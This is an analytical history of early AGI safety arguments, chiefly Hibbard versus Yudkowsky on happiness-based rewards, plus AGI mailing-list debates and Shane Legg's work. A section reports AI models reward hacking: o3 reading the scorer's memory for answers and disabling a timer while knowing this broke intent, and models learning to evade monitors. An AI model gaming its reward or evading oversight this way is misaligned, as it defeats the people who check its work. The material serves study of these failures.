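Voss expected a rational machine to behave well without any motives, but Bill Hibbard thought engineers would have to choose its motives, and he spent more than a decade working out what they should be. He published designs for a safe superintelligence and wanted governments to require anyone building one to follow them. He was not running a project to build AGI himself, and he had no investors or launch date. In 2001 he expected intelligent machines to take up to a century.

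### Human happiness as the reward

Hibbard distrusted rules such as Asimov's laws because every rule is ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat whatever earns it more reward. People would control the machine by choosing what to reward.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for computer graphics researchers, Hibbard (2001) chose human happiness as the basis for a machine's rewards. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build it permanently into a much more powerful machine. The powerful machine would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy. It would also learn to predict future happiness, so it could vaccinate a child even though the child cried.

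Hibbard saw that a carelessly designed machine could raise average happiness by killing unhappy people. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. In his 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he suggested that the machine keep counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible score. If that score were 0, the death would lower the average to about 5.7.

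The 2004 paper also changed how the machine would recognise happiness, because a fixed recogniser would go out of date as people changed. Two learning processes would run together. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The other would learn how to act, rewarded by happiness as the first process defined it.

This version is more flexible but partly circular. The machine learns from people's agreement who is a person, and it uses what it has learned so far to decide whose agreement counts. If it mistook a talking doll for a person, the doll's responses would help train it.

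### From mannequins to smiley faces

Yudkowsky attacked the first version on SL4 in May 2003. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy a reward for happy faces and voices, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work until it could replace people, which made this another case of silent catastrophic failure. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He argued that a baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and later for much more. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

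The comparison with a baby assumes the point in dispute. A baby's simple likings grow into love for a person because human brains evolved to develop that way. A machine with a different design might understand mothers very well and still value only the warmth and the milk.

In June 2006, Yudkowsky posted a draft chapter on AI risk for a book that Bostrom was editing. He quoted the 2001 design as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. The story may be apocryphal, but engineers have to watch for this kind of mistake.

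Hibbard objected on 5 June. He said that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, that he had since replaced the 2001 design, and that a superintelligence would certainly not be fooled by a smiley face. Yudkowsky replied that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted named examples and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He accepted that others could fairly quote his own *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do. He thought Hibbard's 2004 replacement had the same fault, and later suggested that it would produce tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of smiley faces.

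On 7 June, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning inevitably led to "a failure of intelligence" or "a failure of friendliness". Hibbard argued that an unintelligent machine would be no threat. If the machine was intelligent, Yudkowsky had to explain how it could rule the world but not tell a smiley face from a person, which Hibbard thought absurd. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design, one that recognised emotions as accurately as any human and modelled what made each person happy in the long term.

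Yudkowsky answered that he did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence, but that he was discussing friendliness. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's doubt about intelligence made his point about friendliness irrelevant. It doesn't, because Hibbard defined reinforcement learning as a framework that included algorithms nobody had yet invented. If one of them worked, its makers would still have to choose a reward, and Yudkowsky's objection was to the reward.

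### Three smiles and twelve other things

On 12 June, Yudkowsky explained the objection with an example. A young AI learns from 15 labelled items, of which three are positive and twelve negative. After it has become superintelligent, it meets 18 new ones. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

| Items | Training labels | New items | Rule A: a smiling person | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
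|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3 positive | 2 | positive | positive |
| Smiley faces | none | 3 | negative | positive |
| Dogs, cats, boats and cars | 12 negative | 8 | negative | negative |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | none | 5 | negative | negative |

Both rules get all 15 training items right, but on the new items Rule A gives two positives and Rule B gives five. The programmers want Rule A, but nothing in the new items indicates this, and the machine has only the training labels and its own way of generalising from them. Other rules fit the training items too. Even if a rule has to label all items of one kind alike, the machine could label the three kinds it has never seen in 2³ = 8 ways.

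Hibbard had said that the machine would not be *fooled*. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell a smiley face from a smile, since different pictures have different pixels. But a machine that can tell two things apart may not classify them as someone wishes. A librarian can tell a novel from a cookbook and still put both on a shelf for red books. Similarly, a machine that follows Rule B can detect every difference between a person and a drawing and, by its own rule, correctly count both as positive.

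Better examples would help, but more computing power would not, because a network the size of a planet could learn the same wrong rule from the same photographs. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that even simple networks can learn to distinguish smiley faces from human ones. He was right, but someone has to think of including smiley faces in the training, then mannequins, then chirping speakers. Yudkowsky also argued that a young AI could not tile the galaxy with anything, so nobody would have a chance to correct it for doing so. By the time it could, the reward from countless smiley faces would outweigh people's frowns.

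### Would it learn what people mean?

Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He argued that people agree about most classifications, and that almost nobody thinks a tiny smiley face is a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

This is convincing as a prediction about what the machine would know. Yudkowsky's AI has seen 15 items, but Hibbard's would watch and talk to people for years, with many chances to notice that they treat smiley faces differently from people. A machine that could not learn this difference would also have trouble manipulating anyone.

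With this condition, Hibbard moved the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement. To reward the machine for agreeing with people, engineers need a signal that shows when it has agreed, such as a person saying yes. A machine rewarded for that signal has a reason to produce the signal itself, whatever it knows about the people who are supposed to provide it.

Another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, identified the gap more directly. He suggested that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that such people would not look satisfied with their lives, and asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they would not want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell answered, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard said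 the AI would listen, because speech is an important part of how people express emotion. But an AI that listened for that reason would treat a refusal as evidence about happiness, and could override it if it had a way to make the person happier.

The same disagreement returned in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an interview of Hibbard by Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity was intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A con man, for example, learns what his victims value in order to rob them. Hibbard answered that a machine whose goals were an accurate model of human values would not exterminate people, because every reasonable person puts the lowest possible value on extinction. That is true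 of such a machine, but Muehlhauser was asking how anyone would give it those goals. Hibbard said their difference was one of intuition and that he had no proof of a solution.

### Models that know the intention and cheat anyway

Researchers can now test whether a capable system might understand what people want and still pursue its score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 instead searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the part that measured time. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

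This is close to the combination that Hibbard had called inconsistent, although on a small scale. o3 could classify its action as people would, but its training had still produced behaviour that did not follow the classification. Unlike the machine in the smiley-face example, whose own rule is wrong, o3 apparently had the right rule available, so teaching it the human consensus more thoroughly might not have helped.

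Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning, in situations where an unintended action would score well, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. In all four pairs, the trained model took such actions more often, by 32 to 170 per cent.

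But developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, at least the kinds testers know how to look for. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the safety firm Gray Swan found in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of its tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. METR had warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. None of these models had human happiness as its reward, so the results support Yudkowsky's general point about knowledge and motive more than his prediction about Hibbard's design.

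### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually found a fault in the design himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and said his admission made the smiley-face argument moot.

It also answers the question he had put to Yudkowsky in 2006. The machine in this scenario recognises people correctly and understands them well enough to redesign them. Its intelligence is sound, but nobody wanted the result, so this is a failure of friendliness. Powell's machine, which left the pleasure centres switched on, had made people easy to satisfy in much the same way.

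By then Hibbard had a new design, which he presented at the 2012 AGI conference in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. The paper starts from the premise that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but that it is not safe to let a powerful AI act before it has learned them. He therefore divided the work between two agents. The first would only observe people and report a model of the world, including each person's values. Many separate AIs of about human ability would talk to people on its behalf, so it would have no actions of its own to misuse. The second agent would use the finished model to act.

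In simplified form, the second agent gives a possible future the score

U(future) = (1/n) × Σ f(u_d(future))

Here *n* is the number of people and u_d is the value, from 0 to 1, that person *d* would put on that future. The function *f* rises more steeply at low values, so the agent gains most by helping the worst off.

Hibbard had the AI ask a model of each person as they were before it changed anything. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 0.4, and the AI could either improve it until she rated it 0.7 or alter her brain so that she rated the same life 1.0. If the AI asked her afterwards, altering her brain would score higher. But a model of the woman as she was before might rate that future only 0.1, in which case the AI would score higher by improving her life. Hibbard fixed the list of people in the same way, so the AI could not raise its score by creating new people who were easy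 to please.

This repairs the fault by changing the machine's goal, whereas in 2006 he had mostly appealed to what the machine would understand. But the machine could still exploit the way futures are scored. The modelled woman judges each future by briefly exploring a simulation of it, so a future that looked good on a short visit could score higher than one that was good to live in. The machine would be searching for high scores, and some of the highest might come from errors in its model of her.

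Hibbard acknowledged some of the weaknesses. The modelled people would imagine a life without living it, and human values may not fit neatly into numbers. He also had not settled whether the AI should keep updating its goals as real people changed. He proved that the first agent would report its model accurately and do nothing unintended, but wrote that he could not prove the second would avoid all unintended behaviour. The paper nevertheless won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, whose guidelines he had been criticising since 2003.

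### A law about what machines want

Throughout these arguments, Hibbard worried more about a machine's owners than about its errors. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing billions of dollars, which only corporations and governments could afford. He thought corporations would make the machines value profit and governments would make them value political or military power, whatever the researchers wanted.

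This expectation shaped his response to Yudkowsky. The institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" partly for the AI and its programmers to interpret, so that they could correct a fault in the first definition. Hibbard thought a company would interpret the words to suit itself, and wanted a definition that an inspector could check. A government can enforce a reward based on smiles and voices, but a superintelligence can exploit it. Letting the AI refine its own definition may make exploitation harder, though nobody outside the project can easily check the result.

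On 26 May 2003, Hibbard told SL4 that there were three possible policies: ban AI, leave it unregulated, or regulate it. He favoured regulation because he thought people wanted the benefits of AI too much to ban it, and he put the probability of an unsafe outcome without regulation close to 1. He expected projects that evaded the law to be at a disadvantage, because they would have to hide their computers and staff, and a government project could outspend them.

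Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Three days later, Hibbard offered a draft. It required any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. The government would either build such machines itself, as it had built the atomic bomb, or license other projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Treaties would extend the controls to other countries.

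Hibbard said experts would have to improve the draft, and its speed limit is now outdated, since a single AI chip can exceed it at low precision. A greater problem is that the draft also specified the reward. It required a recogniser trained in advance on faces, voices and body language. Hibbard replaced this design the following year and admitted its basic error in 2012. If a government had adopted the draft, the law would have required every licensed project to use a reward that encouraged the machine to alter people. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

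A regulator could have used the inspectors and chip controls to enforce a better reward, or to stop a project that had none. Hibbard continued to call for regulation after he changed the design. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard 2019), he wrote that he suspected the hundreds of voluntary ethics codes for AI were partly meant to replace mandatory standards. By then he most wanted a rule requiring developers to disclose how their systems work and what they use them for.

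## What members of the AGI mailing list said held projects back, 2006–2008

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about what goals a working machine would have. Members of the AGI list, many of whom had their own designs, also argued about why nobody had built one yet. They blamed weak theory, missing data, slow hardware, parts that did not fit together, researchers who pursued separate approaches, and investors, and they seldom mentioned harm in these arguments.

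### Ideas, integration and scattered effort

Goertzel had blamed Webmind's end on money, but he told the interviewer Norm Nason that most earlier AGI projects had gone wrong for conceptual reasons, not because they lacked hardware or funding. He also doubted a view he attributed to Minsky and the computer designer Danny Hillis, that engineers could solve many small problems separately and join the solutions into a general intelligence.

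Goertzel took the same line on Google after giving a talk there in May 2007. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, he retold from memory a joke that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had used to introduce him. Norvig said he had entered "Human-level intelligence" in Google's planning software for 2030, after changing the software to accept dates that far ahead. Within an hour, he said, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

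Goertzel concluded that Google was not seriously trying to build AGI. It had plenty of money, engineers and data, but he thought AGI was "a deep conceptual problem" that great coding and lots of data would not solve. A friend who had interviewed for a job there expected the company to produce a "cute toolbox" of smart algorithms, far from AGI. Goertzel predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it.

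He knew that his own ideas might be the faulty ones. In an article from the same period, he called designing a mind through computer science riskier than copying the brain, because "maybe the designs we think of will fail". He preferred that risk to waiting for neuroscientists to map the brain. Mark Waser, a list member who had read the detailed Novamente design, believed someone could build an AGI on top of it, but he thought parts of the design still depended on a miracle. Novamente was very good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but it had no finished mechanism for reasoning by analogy.

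In April 2008 Ed Porter, who defended Novamente on the list, wrote that apart from the need for powerful parallel hardware and the tools to program it, the only really big problem he knew of was getting everything to work together automatically. Webmind's engineers had run into this problem in 2001.

Another poster thought in July 2007 that the parts needed for AGI already existed, "scattered all over the place", and that ordinary operating systems were bad at connecting them. He promised a demonstration six months after someone gave him $10 million. He estimated that even a modest robot laboratory would cost about $50,000, and that saving that much would take him decades.

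One list member said a hard takeoff might be only hours away, yet he thought the risks were "not all that great". He expected layoffs and gradual medical advances if people like him did nothing, and never explained why such a sudden takeoff would have such mild results. He feared that companies and governments would keep the source code secret, stop independent research and delay life-extending drugs. He wanted AI partly for profit and partly for what he jokingly called his own devious ends, so the prospect of a company controlling it was a more immediate worry for him than the AI escaping his control.

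By October 2008 Goertzel was also blaming a lack of cooperation. He joked that the 2,000 people in the world who were passionate about AGI were moving in 4,000 directions, and he hoped OpenCog would get many of them to work on one design. He thought a couple of dozen people could build an AGI in five to ten years. One member called the forecast outrageous, arguing that nobody had solved a single problem of general intelligence, so Goertzel had no progress to extrapolate from. Another, Brad Paulsen, complained that researchers had often tried to reach human-level language by giving a program a body, and had always failed. Goertzel replied that nobody had tried it properly, since robots and virtual worlds were still too crude. A small humanoid robot cost $20,000 and had serious motor trouble.

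### Investors and due diligence

On 18 November 2007, two members argued about why venture capitalists would not fund AGI. Richard Loosemore, who had a design of his own, accepted that most of them wanted technology already known to be feasible. But he had seen businesses start without such evidence because investors found the idea so plausible. He argued that no prototype could show that a full AGI system would work, so a project could never remove all uncertainty in advance. He said investors who insisted on that certainty could "kiss goodbye to ever getting an AGI".

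J. Andrew Rogers answered that investors who do due diligence have more success, and that venture capitalists who skip it can face lawsuits from the people whose money they manage. He thought AGI founders would do better with wealthy individuals, who can accept terrible odds with their own money. But he warned against taking money from people who invest on a whim, because they can later direct the company with the same poor judgement. He also said that if Loosemore really had the skill to build an AGI, he could first solve an easier computer science problem and use the proceeds to fund the AGI work.

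Webmind and Voss had both tried to pay for research with simpler products, and found this harder than Rogers suggested. But Loosemore's argument also gave investors a good reason to refuse, because if no early result can distinguish a sound AGI design from a hopeless one, a careful investor can judge only by the founder's confidence. Neither Rogers nor Loosemore included harm by a finished machine among the risks to check.

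### Loosemore's complex systems problem

Loosemore's doubts about prototypes came from a broader theory. He called a system "complex" if nobody could work out its overall behaviour by analysing the rules its parts follow. A simple example is the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. The rules contain nothing about movement, yet some patterns crawl across the grid indefinitely, and people discovered them by running the game.

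In April 2008 he wrote that he thought a system would be impossible to understand if its parts remembered what happened to them, changed over time, had individual identities, and responded in strongly nonlinear ways. A concept in a mind could easily have all four features. The concept "dog" might store past encounters with dogs, change after a bite, have its own links to other concepts, and stay inactive until a clue pushes it over a threshold.

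Loosemore thought AI researchers made a mistake when they inferred a mind's mechanisms from its behaviour. People may reason roughly as probability theory recommends, for example, without the parts of their minds calculating probabilities. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he compared such researchers to the astronomers who kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model of the planets instead of replacing it. *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, an SL4 message of September 2005, says that a system built on this mistake runs comfortably with a few well-chosen pieces of knowledge, then "gradually seizes up" as more is added, much as flat tiles fit a gently curved surface well enough until there are many of them.

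On the AGI list, he described an imaginary mind made of "concept-builder" units that fight, sleep, have offspring and become obsessed with each other. From outside, the units look orderly. One seems to stand for a chair, and a new one seems to combine two older concepts. An engineer copies the orderly 99 per cent and omits the rest as noise. But evolution had found a balance that depended on that noise, so the copy is much less intelligent. The engineer cannot work out what to put back, because the missing mechanism looks nothing like its effect on the whole.

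That leaves trial and error, which is hopeless without a good starting point. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 designs

Testing one design a day would take nearly 2,900 years. If copying human psychology settles 12 of the choices correctly, only 2⁸ = 256 designs remain, and testing them would take less than nine months. Loosemore therefore wanted to stay as close as possible to the human mind and test many variants. He thought Goertzel would build a tidy system and then search for whatever it lacked, and that this search might take about as long as evolution did.

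Loosemore said nobody could measure beforehand the chance that minds were complex in this sense, and that ignoring the problem, if it was real, would do enough harm to justify assuming the worst. He did not claim to know that minds were complex in this way. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way in 2003, when Goertzel asked him how likely a disaster was and he could not give a number. Yet Loosemore named Yudkowsky as the prime example of a researcher who reacted to the complexity argument with fury.

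Porter objected that engineers had already built many AI systems with all four features and that these worked much as planned, though he could not name one offhand. Loosemore replied that he had meant only that engineers could not extend narrow systems into general ones. He said they had hidden the problem by "mollycoddling" their programs, running them briefly or in restricted environments. Porter pointed out that the original blog post contained no such limit and no way to calculate how large a system had to be before it failed. This time he named Google as a counterexample. Its search system remembered, adapted, distinguished individual users and made nonlinear decisions, but had stayed stable for about a decade. Without a threshold, Loosemore could dismiss any working program as too small to count. He also cited fifty years of disappointing AI results as what his theory would predict,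 but slow computers would have produced the same results.

Goertzel agreed that people could not set all of an AGI's parameters, but he thought it could tune itself. A slightly simpler component would adjust each one, down to the most basic parts, which would need little adjustment. James Ratcliff sided with Goertzel in an exchange around December 2007. Loosemore answered Ratcliff with the example of a program that stores the statement "I like cats" with a truth value of 0.9. If the whole scheme of truth values broke down as the program grew, he argued, self-tuning could change 0.9 to 0.8 but would never lead the program to rebuild itself without truth values.

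Ratcliff thought any workable design had to be able to explain its reasoning. He called a system that made decisions without doing so "a very scary thought". This was one of the few comments in the dispute about danger, though he seems to have been thinking mainly of irrational decisions.

### Could an unpredictable mind have stable motives?

If Loosemore was right, nobody could have the kind of guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted. In the earlier SL4 argument, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005) had set out Wilson's own position and, to a lesser extent, the Singularity Institute's. That position required "a certain amount of strong predictability". A designer cannot get that by analysing a system's parts if the behaviour of the whole cannot be predicted from them.

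Loosemore nevertheless believed that a suitable motivational system could keep a machine's motives stable. The two claims can both be true. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a tank of gas, but the pressure is steady because it averages over an enormous number of them. A machine's motives might be steady for a similar reason. Suppose the majority of 100 independent influences determines whether an action is acceptable, and each influence is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The probability that more than half are wrong is less than one in 10²⁴.

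That tiny figure depends on the influences being independent. If one fault affects all 100, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of failure could be as high as 10 per cent. Loosemore's complex systems have many strongly interacting parts, so he could not assume independence. He could test for it, but he had also warned that a system may work well when small and fail as it grows, so a good result on a small machine would be weak evidence about a large one.

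Copying people might help keep an AGI's motives stable, since most adults do not suddenly change what they care about. But the concept-builder story applies to motives too. An engineer who leaves out 1 per cent of a human-like design, taking it for noise, might remove something that keeps the system's goals steady. Loosemore's theory therefore allows for stable motives but gives little reason to expect them.

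Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later argued that the brain's complexity makes AGI impossible, so people need not fear it. They said that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, and that no mathematical model could capture a system so complex. Loosemore never claimed that AGI was impossible. Evolution is an obvious problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because it produced brains without modelling them.

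### Mahoney and the price of knowledge

Matt Mahoney, who worked on data compression, thought people underestimated how much information an AGI would need. In July 2007 another member quoted his view that an ordinary PC might have enough computing power to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Mahoney relied on estimates of the memory required by Alan Turing and the psychologist Thomas Landauer, both around a billion bits. That is 125 megabytes, about a quarter of the memory in the PC that ran Voss's prototype. Mahoney thought that training data was missing, and that it could come only from "the experience of growing up in a human body".

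By September 2008, members were arguing about money. Steve Richfield thought a billion dollars, split among every approach, would show where the easy gains were, and he doubted that success would take a trillion. Mahoney replied that researchers had made the easy gains by the early 1960s, and listed 18 works on neural networks, translation, theorem proving, games, and speech and handwriting recognition as evidence. He said progress since then had been mostly incremental, although Google and Microsoft had billions to spend and strong reasons to spend them, and concluded, "Maybe the problem really is hard."

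His list is less discouraging than he thought. Building a very small neural network in 1958 did not exhaust what neural networks can do. The early programs may have stalled because their computers were so slow.

He still had a good reason to expect a high cost. In 2019 he was telling Goertzel that an AI can collect knowledge from people only as fast as they communicate, about 150 words a minute each. That is 9,000 words an hour. If someone had to pay people $10 an hour to talk, the cost would be:

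| Words needed | Hours of talk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 111 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1,000 trillion | 111 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The wage and the totals are illustrations, but they show how Richfield's billion could become a trillion, depending on how much an AGI must learn that nobody has written down. Goertzel answered that Mahoney's limit made no sense, because face-recognition programs had learned from huge collections of photographs at once. He argued that an AI that understood language could likewise read the web.

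A high price would make some kinds of misbehaviour less likely. If an AGI costs a trillion dollars, a small team can't start one in a basement, the way Yudkowsky planned to in 2000. Only governments and very large companies could afford it, so Hibbard's inspectors would know where to look. Building it would also take long enough for other people to notice. But the price affects only who can build a dangerous machine and when, not the finished machine's goals, and copying a finished program is cheap. Goertzel also expected the price to fall until one clever person could build an AGI in a year.

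### How later systems were built

Companies went on to build capable general systems from neural networks, which Mahoney had listed as fruit already picked. Such a network is a long series of simple calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program gives it an example, such as a passage with the next word hidden, and measures the error in its answer. The program then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text, pictures and code.

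This history strongly supports the members who blamed a lack of data and computing power. Mahoney was right about data but apparently wrong that a PC would be powerful enough, at least for the methods that worked. The data also did not have to come from growing up in a body. Goertzel was right in 2019 that machines could learn from the web, though he had the order partly reversed, since they learned to handle language well by reading the web.

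In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been invested in making networks and their training data larger. That money was spread across many companies' systems, so no single system cost that much. Marcus argued that scaling had failed to produce AGI. But the models kept improving, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra almost perfectly solved the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

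Goertzel's diagnosis of Google has held up less well. Coding skill and large amounts of data produced far more general ability than he expected, without an agreed theory of cognition. Google bought an AGI company, DeepMind, in 2014, but its own researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. The transformer was a new idea, so thinkers mattered too, but it was an idea about how to process sequences efficiently, not the understanding of mind that Goertzel thought essential. He could fairly answer that nobody had built a full AGI by 2026. In that year he expected one around 2029, a year before the date in Norvig's joke.

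Rogers was closer to right about funding than Loosemore. Small neural networks did useful work, such as recognising images or translating, and larger ones did it better. Investors could therefore watch progress before they risked billions, which was the kind of evidence Loosemore had thought impossible. This does not show that a prototype could have settled the prospects of Novamente or of Loosemore's own design, because a design that works only when all its parts are present may offer investors nothing to check until it is complete.

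The other explanations remain largely untested. Developers avoided much of Porter's integration problem by training one large network instead of connecting dozens of hand-built modules, so nobody learned whether a well-funded team could have made the modules work together. Many research groups converged on one approach, as Goertzel had hoped, but only after neural networks began to outperform other methods. Persuading everyone to join OpenCog in 2008 might have sped up progress, or it might have committed them all to a design that did not work.

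Loosemore was right to doubt that engineers could write out the mechanisms of a mind as tidy, meaningful parts. A trained network has no labelled truth value for "I like cats". Its knowledge is spread over numbers that are very hard to interpret, much as in the alternative he described to Ratcliff. But he also thought builders who did not closely copy the human mind would face an almost endless search. Training avoids that search because the program can calculate how a small change to each number will affect the network's error, even when no engineer understands what the number does.

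Developers can also often forecast how much a network's average error will fall as they enlarge it, but they have more trouble forecasting particular behaviour. OpenAI did not intend o3 to disable the timer in METR's speed test, and nobody could have predicted that by examining the model's individual numbers. So Loosemore seems to have been wrong about how complexity would affect capability, but his warning still applies to predicting how a capable system will behave.

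## Shane Legg: from Webmind to DeepMind

Unlike most members of the AGI list, many of whom he argued with, Shane Legg eventually had the money to find out whether his ideas would work. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind and for Voss at Adaptive AI, took a doctorate under Hutter, and in 2010 founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He already knew the mathematics behind AIXI from his master's thesis in Auckland, which, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, was on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that Hutter later extended.

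### A scale of intelligence and a limit on proof

Legg did his doctoral research at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent π in a way that can be written as

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce it, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The sum covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight.

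Voss had rejected evolving an AGI partly because nobody could measure general intelligence on a single scale. Legg, who had worked for Voss, now had such a scale and suggested using it to guide the evolution of an AGI, though he did not know how well this would work. Nobody can compute K exactly, so someone would first have to turn the definition into a practical test. The scale also measures only how much reward an agent earns, so an agent that earns its reward by spreading a disease can score as highly as one that earns it by curing the disease. Legg wrote that power "amplifies intention" and is neither good nor evil in itself.

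He also proved a limit on prediction. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. The second program is slightly longer than the first. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be roughly that complex. Legg showed that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor, although such programs exist.

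Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* suggests that a similar proof might rule out provably Friendly AI, and mentions that Legg once sketched such a proof on his blog but that it was not solid. A commenter there pointed out that one could avoid the problem by assuming that an AI is powerful and proving only that, if so, it is safe. Legg noted that many of the difficulties disappear if the sequences' computation time is limited. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that mathematics alone will produce a powerful AI, but it has little bearing on whether a given AI can be safe.

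### The warning in the thesis

Legg discussed danger in his last chapter but gave no probability of disaster and no date. He argued that people should prepare at once, because intelligent machines had at least a small chance of appearing in the foreseeable future and would have very large effects.

He based this partly on hardware. Like de Garis, he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2008 managed about 10¹⁵. He thought that if the estimate for the brain was a hundred times too low, sufficiently powerful computers would take another ten years. He did not claim to know which approach would succeed, but he thought it was "not obvious that they will all fail".

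Legg expected that once someone had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger machine would soon follow. He thought the result might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wanted people to start discussing these outcomes early because moral questions take a long time to settle. His example was racial and gender equality, which people had debated for centuries and many still did not accept.

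Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. In June 2008 he also hoped that his introduction to AIXI, a theoretical machine that nobody could build, would encourage others to use the theory to study safety.

### Does safety work need a design?

A few months later, Legg was more sceptical about working on theory first in his comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's essay on why he had stopped trying to build an AI. The comments are certainly Legg's, because Yudkowsky addressed him by his full name in a reply and Legg responded.

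As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky wanted an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before anyone built a powerful AGI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected that someone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would "probably miss some important things". He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race to build one.

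The objection about missing things concerns knowledge, and it has held up fairly well. One way to supervise a current AI model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. A theorist working from AIXI's definition would have had no reason to study this, because AIXI does not write out its reasoning. But theorists can find some faults without a practical design. Dai argued in 2002 that AIXI would take control of its own reward, long before METR caught o3 tampering with a timer to improve its score.

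Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness problems are AGI problems in which the designer has ruled out large parts of the solution space as unstable. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. This concedes part of Legg's point, because if safety is a property of the whole design, nobody can finish the safety work separately. Another commenter went further, saying that a complete solution to Friendliness would have to be a working AGI, since even a numerical error in the finished program could change its values.

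They still disagreed about when to build. Legg's point about knowledge does not settle this, because researchers can study a detailed design without running it at full power. In 2003, Goertzel had also wanted to learn from practical systems, but he meant to do so by building them.

### Is it worth arriving first?

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, disputed the race argument, telling Legg that there was "no point in getting there faster" unless he knew his plan would lead to a good outcome. Nesov accepted that someone might gain a crucial insight into Friendliness by thinking about AGI, but he wanted people to treat such work as study, like learning statistics, not as a real attempt to build AGI.

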